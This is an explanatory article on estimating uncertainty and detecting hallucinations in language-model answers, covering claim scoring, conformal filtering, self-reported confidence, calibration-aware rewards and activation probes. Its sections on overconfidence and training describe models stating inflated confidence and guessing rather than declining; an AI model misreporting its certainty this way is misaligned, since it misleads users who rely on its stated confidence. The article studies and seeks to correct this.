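Giving the entailment model the whole preceding sentence instead of the claim's own words lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59, because the model then classified too many alternatives as having the same meaning. Scoring function words like any other word lowered the AUROC by 0.03. The size of the entailment model hardly mattered; one with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

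### The first biography tests

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on English biographies of 100 famous people, written by four models that are now old. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, labeled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia and marked between 71% and 89% of them as supported. The table compares the new score with the best of four older ones, which included multiplying the word probabilities and asking the model directly whether the claim is true.

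| Model | AUROC, claim-conditioned probability | AUROC, best older score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13b | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13b | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The improvement was consistent but the ranking was still weak. All the scores did worse as more of each biography was included. The models tended to open with well-known facts, and their later sentences were less reliable.

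The results look better in the human evaluation, where two annotators with access to Wikipedia checked 100 claims by Vicuna and a claim counted as supported only if both agreed. Against these labels, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FactScore's verdicts. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can compete with a tool that looks facts up, but the evidence is thin. Only about 30 of the 100 claims were false, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. FactScore is also at a disadvantage because AUROC measures how well a method ranks claims, and FactScore gives only a yes or a no.

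Such a ranking can mislead a checker. "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators marked false, had an uncertainty of 0.141, while "Tiger Woods is a professional golfer" had 0.276. A checker who followed the scores would have looked up the claim about Woods first.

### Results from MUCH

Dentan and colleagues retested the score in *MUCH* on four newer but small open models from the Llama, Ministral and Gemma families. Between them, the models gave eight answers to each of about 200 factual questions per language, and each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled every claim. The benchmark keeps only the answers where the two agreed on every claim, which left 4,873 answers and 20,751 claims, or 61% of the original claims. This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy, and two human annotators largely agreed with them. It also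 removes ambiguous claims that a checker would face in real use, so the scores may be better here than in practice.

Claim-conditioned probability again came first, with an AUROC of 0.772. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a much simpler score, reached 0.737. For this small gain, claim-conditioned probability took 124% as long to compute as the answers took to generate, because the entailment model had to judge many alternatives at every position. The simpler score took less than 1% as long. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of 3% to 8% for claim-conditioned probability, but they used other hardware and longer texts and didn't count the time for splitting and matching claims. I'd suggest timing the method on the actual system before relying on either figure.

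Even with an AUROC of 0.772, a checker who wants few false alarms would miss many errors. With the cut-off set to flag 10% of true claims, the score flagged 48% of the false ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, roughly the proportion in *MUCH*, the checker would review about 214 claims and find errors in 144 of them, or about two-thirds, but miss the other 156 errors. With a stricter cut-off, at which 80% of the flagged claims were false, the score flagged only 23.5% of the errors.

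The scores were also less accurate in French, Spanish and German than in English. Dentan and colleagues blame the entailment models, which work best in English.

### Comparing claim scores on Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4

Many commercial models do not provide ten alternatives at every position, so claim-conditioned probability is often unavailable. Bouchard and colleagues therefore compared scores that need only text, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since surpassed these five, but all five are far more capable than the models in the first biography tests.

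Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body, and mountains. It also produced ten sampled answers to every request for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each claim right or wrong against the matching Wikipedia article, excluding opinions. Because Gemini had also written some of the answers and might favour its own, GPT-4o regraded a selection of the claims. The two judges agreed on 89% to 92% of them, and agreement was no lower on other models' answers than on Gemini's.

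The simplest score compares each claim directly with the sampled answers. An entailment model estimates the probability that each sampled answer implies the claim, and the score is the average:

confidence(claim) = (1/m) × Σ P(sampled answer implies the claim)

Here m is the number of sampled answers. If seven of ten sampled biographies clearly give 1931 as the person's birth year, the confidence is about 0.7.

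A second method also splits the sampled answers into claims and links every distinct claim to the answers that imply it. Claims near the centre of the resulting network get high confidence. A third method turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times, and measures whether the replies agree. This adapts the version of semantic entropy that Farquhar and colleagues used on biographies written by GPT-4. The study also tested three methods on whole sentences, as well as the models' stated confidence in each claim.

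The table gives the average AUROC over the five models, using the best version of each method for each model and collection. The generations include those used to split the answer and to sample other answers, where the method needs them.

| What the method compares | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra generations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim with whole sampled answers | 0.77 | 0.69 | 11 |
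| Claims and answers in a network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 31 |
| Replies to a question about each claim | 0.63 | 0.57 | About 176 |
| Nothing: the model states its confidence in each claim | 0.64 | 0.62 | About 26 |
| Each sentence with whole sampled answers | 0.69 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Each sentence with the closest sampled sentences | 0.64 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Replies to questions about each sentence | 0.67 | 0.59 | About 65 |

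The direct comparison performed best for the amount of computation it needed. It had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and collection and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. The network's small lead in biographies hardly justifies almost three times as many generations and three times as many judgements by the entailment model. Bouchard and colleagues also varied the number of sampled answers. Increasing it from one to three raised the direct comparison's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five usually added less than 0.01. Five samples would cut the extra generations from 11 to six.

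In the direct comparison, a sampled biography could support a claim, contradict it or not mention it. Scoring claims by support worked better for every model and collection than scoring them by the absence of contradiction, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. A claim that the model's other biographies leave out is evidently more likely to be false, even if none of them contradicts it. However, a true but minor fact can also look doubtful because few of the other answers had room for it.

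The question method failed because small claims are often hard to turn into good questions. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", one could ask what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so several different replies would be correct. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem but gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger claims that contained several facts, which may explain their better results.

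With an AUROC of about 0.8, a checker can find most of the errors by checking half of the claims. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies averaged 22 claims, of which about 72% were right, so a typical biography had about six errors. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims, about 90% of the rest were right. The 11 claims they kept therefore contained about one error, so someone who checked the 11 they removed would find about five of the six errors, compared with about three from checking 11 claims at random.

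The advantage would be smaller for the scientific and geographical questions, where even the best method reached only 0.67 for the same model. The study chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so its results give little indication of how well the scores work on obscure topics, where models probably make more mistakes. It also did not test claim-conditioned probability or any other way of scoring single claims or sentences from token probabilities. The AUROC is 0.77 both here and in *MUCH*, but this does not show that the two methods are equally good, because the studies used different models, questions and ways of splitting answers.

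### Conformal factuality

A ranking shows which claims to check first but not when to stop. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses labelled answers to set a confidence cut-off, then deletes every claim at or below it. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and the method guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that all the remaining claims in an answer are true.

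The cut-off comes from a calibration set, a collection of answers in which somebody has labelled every claim true or false. For each of these answers, the method finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims. This is simply the confidence of the false claim that looked most reliable. It then sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in this position, where n is the number of labelled answers:

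position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose there are nine labelled answers. Two have no false claims, so they need a cut-off of 0. In the other seven, the most confident false claims score 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88. For an 80% guarantee, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest of these nine values (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. For 90% it is the ninth, 0.88. For 95% the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth value, so the method would have to delete every claim. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labelled answers.

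The guarantee holds because, if a new answer comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among theirs. The new answer therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of needing a cut-off no higher than the eighth value. Even random confidence scores would give the same guarantee, but many false claims would then have high scores, and the cut-off would have to be so high that little text would be left.

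The guarantee applies to whole answers rather than individual claims. An 80% guarantee means that, on average, at most one filtered answer in five still contains a false claim. That average is taken over possible calibration sets as well as answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly drew 25 labelled answers to set the cut-off and tested it on 25 others, the share of entirely correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A user who labels 25 answers and asks for 80% could well get 70% or 90%.

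The experiments used GPT-4 and 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three collections: biographies, real search questions and mathematics problems. A claim's confidence was the number of times it appeared in five other sampled answers. Before filtering, only about a quarter of the biographies were free of errors, and raising this to about 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. Around 75% of the answers to search questions were free of errors before filtering, and raising this by 15 percentage points meant deleting about a quarter of the claims. A similar gain on the mathematics problems meant deleting about a tenth.

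The filtered text can still be useful. In one biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, filtering removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his newspaper, books and teaching. A checker could also look up the claims below the cut-off instead of deleting them, keep the true ones, and rely on the guarantee for the claims above it. For biographies like these, the checker would look up about half of the claims, and there would be an 80% chance that the other half contained no errors.

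### How many true claims the filter deletes

In the Gemini biographies, deleting the less certain 11 of 22 claims removes about five false claims and about six of the 16 true ones. About one error per biography remains, and guaranteeing that 80% of biographies are entirely correct would probably require deleting much more.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the loss to how the method sets its cut-off, which depends only on the most confident false claim in each labelled answer. In the example with nine answers, a single false claim puts the cut-off for a 90% guarantee at 0.88, so the method removes every true claim that scores 0.80 in a later answer.

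Noh and colleagues replace this with a running product. Their method sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true, multiplies their estimated probabilities in that order, and keeps claims as long as the product stays at or above the cut-off. If four claims have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, the products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.86 and 0.60, so a cut-off of 0.80 keeps the first three. They also combine scores from several language models to make the probabilities more accurate. In their tests, this kept substantially more claims than earlier methods while still meeting the target.

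They also set a separate cut-off for each group of questions, because an average guarantee can hide large differences between groups. A filter could produce entirely correct answers 95% of the time on one medical topic and 65% on another, and still meet an 80% target overall. Separate cut-offs prevent this, but each group needs its own labelled answers, and the filter removes more text from answers in small groups. Other researchers vary the cut-off with the question. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a numerical representation of the prompt to predict how strict the filter should be, then sets the final cut-off with a second set of labelled answers.

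*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that filtering claims one at a time suits biographies better than arguments. A biography still makes sense without its subject's date of birth, but removing an uncertain step from a proof can leave a later step that is true but no longer follows from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining steps to support each other. This method requires knowing which steps depend on which, and that information may not be available in practice.

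### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they do not. The study uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives reference documents along with the question. It covers biographies, search questions and mathematics, with open models from several families. It assumes that the documents always contain what the model needs, which is a favourable condition because a real search often returns the wrong page.

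Even with matching calibration data, a high target produced many empty answers. An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success under the usual measure. Chen and colleagues also report how often any claim survives and whether the surviving text still contains enough correct information to answer the question, because a filter can meet its target while doing badly on both.

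They then set the cut-off with labelled claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from small open models. The share of entirely correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large in mathematics. Some scores met the target for one model, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they did not reliably meet it for other models. Anyone who changes the model behind a filter should therefore label new answers and set the cut-off again.

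A small entailment model that compared each claim with the reference document did as well as or better than a large language model asked to rate the claim, and used far less computation. But this comparison is already a form of verification, and it requires a suitable document.

In the hardest test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones written to resemble mistakes the model might make. The share of entirely correct answers fell sharply below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the stricter cut-off left many more answers with no claims.

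## Asking the model how sure it is

A cheaper way to get an uncertainty score is to ask the model itself. There are three common ways to do this.

The first way is to compute P(True), a score that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer again and has to choose between "yes, this is correct" and "no". The score comes from the probabilities of the two options, whichever one the model picks:

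P(True) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other words share the rest, the score is 0.75. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 names the US state that produces the most peaches. Three of its four sampled answers were California, which is correct, and scored 0.98 or 0.99. The fourth was Georgia and scored 0.42. Because the model is scoring whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", a true but unhelpful answer could also score low.

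The second way is to have the model write down its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a prompt that begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered ten phrases instead, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.

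The third way is self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer in a second pass and judges whether it is true. A written verdict has only two values, so it can't rank the answers that pass. Using the probability the model assigns to the word "True" gives a finer scale, but makes the method a form of P(True).

| Procedure | Example of the extra prompt | Score | Needs token probabilities? |
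|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | "Question: When did the bridge open? Proposed answer: 1932. Is this correct? A) Yes B) No" | Probability of A as a share of A and B | Yes |
| Stated confidence | "How likely is your answer to be right? Reply with a number from 0 to 100." | The number | No |
| Self-verification | "Check the proposed answer for mistakes, then reply True or False." | The verdict, or the probability of "True" | Only for the probability |

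### What the main providers reveal

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities. The companies with the strongest closed models now mostly withhold them.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so P(True) is unavailable on both. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, but it turns reasoning off. Support was already inconsistent in the previous generation. Users in a developers' forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen word but often gave errors when asked for the alternatives. The chosen word's probability is nearly enough for P(True), because if "yes" has a probability of 0.8, "no" can have at most 0.2.

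Google went from offering token probabilities to withholding them in about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for the Gemini models on Google's cloud service. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply confirmed that the omission was intentional for all 3.x models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* covers the service that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. It lists the request for token probabilities as "Ignored" and the field that would hold them as "Always empty".

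For most of the strongest closed models, then, a checker can use stated confidence, a written verdict or repeated sampling, but not P(True).

### Self-verification against token probabilities

A second pass is worth the extra computation only if it finds errors better than the token probabilities from the first pass. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two on five small open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

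Phalod scored each option by the log probability of its text and took the highest-scoring option as the answer, so the models did not write anything. One version of the score added up the log probabilities of the option's tokens, and the other averaged them. Phalod then converted each version's scores into probabilities that summed to 1 over the options, and used the chosen option's probability as the confidence. The two versions can give very different confidences. If two four-token options have total log probabilities of −4 and −8, the first gets a confidence of 0.98 from the totals but only 0.73 from the averages.

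For self-verification, the same model received the question and the answer chosen by the averages, and had to reply "True" or "False". The score was the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The table gives the AUROC of each score with the study's default prompt.

| Questions and model | Average log probability | Total log probability | Self-verification |
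|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge: Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| ARC-Challenge: Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge: TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| ARC-Challenge: DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen2.5 7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
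| TruthfulQA: Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA: TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| TruthfulQA: DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

The best result came from self-verification with Qwen2.5 7B on the science questions. The model got about 40% of them wrong, or about 398 in 1,000. Among the half of its answers with the highest self-verification scores, only 12.1% were wrong. Checking the other 500 answers would therefore find about 337 of the errors, compared with 199 from checking 500 at random.

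But the gain shrinks or disappears under several conditions, the first of which is a better baseline. Averaged log probabilities were close to useless on the science questions, so almost any score would have beaten them. Against total log probabilities, the gain falls from 0.33 to 0.13 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.21 to 0.07 for both Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-2. For Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-2, the totals also left slightly fewer errors among the most confident half of the answers (30% against 32%, and 25% against 27%). Choosing an option by its total sometimes gives a different answer from choosing by its average, and probably gave more correct answers to begin with.

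Self-verification also did much worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The totals beat it there for all five models, and they don't require a second pass. Phalod suggests that self-verification may detect weak reasoning but miss false statements that read fluently, though the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to test this.

The weakest models showed no improvement. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only about 28% of the science questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge to check an answer with. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, which means its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones, so checking the lowest-scoring answers first would find fewer errors than checking at random.

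Finally, the prompt's wording can decide the result. Phalod tried a second prompt that differed only in its opening sentence, which presented the task as an audit. This hardly changed the results on the science questions, but it raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620, just above that of the averaged log probabilities.

Better ranking did not bring better calibration either. For Qwen2.5 7B on the science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.17 with averaged log probabilities to 0.24 with self-verification. I'd use the score to rank answers, and test it on a few hundred labelled examples from the actual task before adding a second pass.

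### Small models can rank their own answers

The weakest models failed to judge their own answers, but Kapikiran and colleagues found that this ability is not limited to capable models. They tested five models with 3 billion to 120 billion or more parameters on TruthfulQA, general academic questions and medical entrance exams. The models wrote their own answers, and gpt-oss-120b graded them. The table averages the results over the three sets of questions.

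| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35% | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 31% | 0.63 |

Accuracy falls steadily down the table, but AUROC does not. Oddly, P(True) for gpt-oss-120b was no better than chance on any collection, even though the model's ordinary token probabilities worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.69 for the length-adjusted version. Like the DeepSeek model in Phalod's study, gpt-oss-120b normally writes out its reasoning before answering. Both studies took the score from a single word, which may be a poor method for such models.

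Kapikiran and colleagues also had each model write four answers, pick the best, and judge that one. Adding "None of the above" to the choices raised the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for GPT-4.1 and Ministral, because a high probability for that option suggests that all four answers are bad. Ministral's best score on the medical questions, 0.74, came from a method of this kind, compared with 0.65 for plain P(True). No method was best throughout. The paper's main comparison between models uses the best of nine methods for each model and collection, chosen after seeing the results, so every model looks somewhat better than it would in use.

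The finding is useful for anyone who has to run a small model, but a similar AUROC does not make its answers equally safe. Ministral got about 80% of the medical questions wrong, so even with a perfect ranking, a checker would have to review that share of its answers to catch every error.

### Overconfidence

You can ask any model how confident it is, but the number it gives is usually too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on hard questions with ten options each, and the models answered only 16% to 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Some replies contained no number that a program could extract.

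In another test, a model gives its confidence in each of four options, only one of which can be right, so the four numbers should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), they added up to between 198% and 315% when each option was presented as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when it was presented as the user's. Presenting an answer as someone else's therefore seems to reduce the overconfidence, but it doesn't remove it.

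One possible remedy is to make the model divide 100% confidence among several candidate answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that earlier work found this improved calibration on several datasets with a limited set of possible answers, especially for smaller models. But it worsened calibration for the small model Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics.

Stated confidence is also often a poor way to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of seven frontier models failed a test of whether it carried valid information about correctness. That result may be too negative for models in general, since stated confidence did better than chance on the open models in Chejarla's study, though repeated sampling did much better.

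### Bunching and ties

Part of the weakness comes from models reusing a few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. Across all the reviews, it used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Across four datasets, the five most common values accounted for an average of 92% of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reused a few values, and turning reasoning on or off did not change this.

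Suppose a model gives 100 claims these confidence scores: 5 claims at 80%, 10 at 85%, 25 at 90% and 60 at 95%. Someone with time to check 20 would take the 15 claims scored below 90%, then have to pick 5 of the 25 at 90% at random. With time for 50, they would check the 40 claims scored below 95% and pick the other 10 at random from the 60 at 95%.

Ties also limit where a cut-off can go. In the film reviews, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to set aside 39.7%, because the next available cut-off removed a large block of tied answers.

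Merdjanovska and colleagues break the ties with token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it also has probabilities for the other digits it could have written in each place. Their score is the average of the possible digits, weighted by probability:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

Suppose a model answers "95", with a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 as the first digit, and 0.9 for 5 and 0.1 for 0 as the second. The first digit contributes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 and the second 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the score becomes 92.5. Another "95" with a higher probability for the 9 would score higher instead of tying with this one.

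This gave at least 630 distinct values per collection instead of 8 to 12, at no extra cost. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews meant setting aside 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But AUROC, which measures the overall ranking, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. These were labelling tasks, so the effect on hallucinations could differ.

The method cannot work where the provider hides token probabilities. Asking for the two most likely answers with a confidence for each needs only text. It had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.689, but the confidence values were just as tightly clustered. Averaging the stated confidence over four samples spread the values out more and had an AUROC of 0.678, but it requires generating four responses instead of one. Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples, as Chejarla did, also helps break ties.

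### Why training encourages confident guessing

Much of the training behind today's reasoning models uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts an answer and a program rewards good results. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours the guess. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't discourage it from claiming to be 95% sure.

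*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that ordinary training of this kind harms calibration. It proposed a reward that also depends on the stated confidence. If q is the confidence as a fraction, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = result − (q − result)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The table shows the effect for the guess with a 30% chance of being right.

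| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.33 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Stating the honest figure of 30% earns the highest average reward. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It also still earns slightly more by guessing than by refusing, but the reader can now tell from the stated confidence that the answer is a guess.

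The reward encourages a model to be calibrated and also to state higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it states 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.36 on average, but it earns 0.45 if it states 90% and 30% where they apply.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic penalty would fail here, even though it also rewards honest probabilities. The penalty has no upper limit, so an honest guess can lose more reward than it gains. In the 30% case, the average reward would be about −0.31. The model could get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the average reward for an honest attempt is never below 0.

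*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that models trained this way stated better-calibrated confidence without losing accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. These rewards require questions with known answers, so it is less clear how well the calibration carries over to questions whose answers a program can't check.

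### Current frontier models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several flagship models of mid-2026, most of which have since been replaced, to state their confidence. In one test, the models read values from images of charts and tables and answered questions about them.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
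| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 96% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94% | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 89% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |

Models are no longer always overconfident, at least on easy questions. Four of the six models were right more often than their stated confidence implied, and only Gemini was far too confident. But these averages don't show whether a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

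Sánchez also gave flagship models 41 harder tasks that required searching financial documents. Accuracy was between 83% and 89% when the folder held only the relevant documents, and between 68% and 81% when it also held many others. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If so, their stated confidence would not help in choosing what to check. The test was small, and several of its conclusions depended on how strictly the automatic grader marked the answers.

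A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives none for declining. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

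The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including refusals and partial answers. The two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%, so when they can't answer correctly, they nearly always decline. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. If its score of 67 is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%.

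The model with the most right answers therefore still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, and a checker has to find those guesses. But a low rate of guessing isn't enough to make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, which it can achieve by declining most of the questions it doesn't know, however many there are.

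## Detectors trained on the model's internal activity

The scores described so far come from a model's output: its text, its token probabilities or its stated confidence. A probe is a small classifier that uses the computation behind that output. As a language model produces each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The probe takes a hidden state and, here, estimates the probability that the current word belongs to a false claim. Researchers train it on answers in which a person or another model has marked the false parts.

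The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

p(token belongs to an error) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h₁, h₂, … are the numbers in the hidden state, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with three. If the hidden state is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.4, −1.0) and the constant is −0.5, the total is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, which σ converts to a probability of about 0.55.

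Running a probe takes almost no extra time, because the model has already computed the hidden state. But only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, so outside users of closed models cannot use a probe.

### Training a probe on long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that work while the model is still writing. Their method has four steps:

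1. Collect long answers. The prompts cover general topics, famous people, court cases and requests for citations, and ask for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.
2. Label the entities, such as people, organizations, places, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet finds each one in the text, searches the web, and marks it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two both count as hallucinated.
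3. Train the probe on hidden states from a layer near the end of the network.
4. Score each token as the model produces it. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

Labelling entities instead of claims ties the labels to exact tokens and lets the probe score them before the sentence ends. But often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore uses every token in an entity at first, then gradually shifts to the highest-scoring one.

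Claude's labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers used the same process to label the long answers in the test set, so a probe could be marked correct there for repeating Claude's mistakes.

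A stronger version of the probe also trains LoRA adapters, small add-on modules in the earlier layers. The adapters can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training kept the change very small with little loss of accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Score | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
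| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The linear probe did not always score highest on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia to the probe's 0.92, and semantic entropy scored very slightly higher than the probe in mathematics. The evaluation also omits claim-conditioned probability and the direct comparison of claims with sampled answers, which did best in the earlier tests on long answers.

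In the long factual answers, the probe with adapters flagged 72% of hallucinated entities and token entropy flagged 30%, with the cut-off set to flag 10% of supported entities. If 300 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, a checker using the probe would review about 287 entities and find 217 errors, while one using token entropy would review about 161 and find 91.

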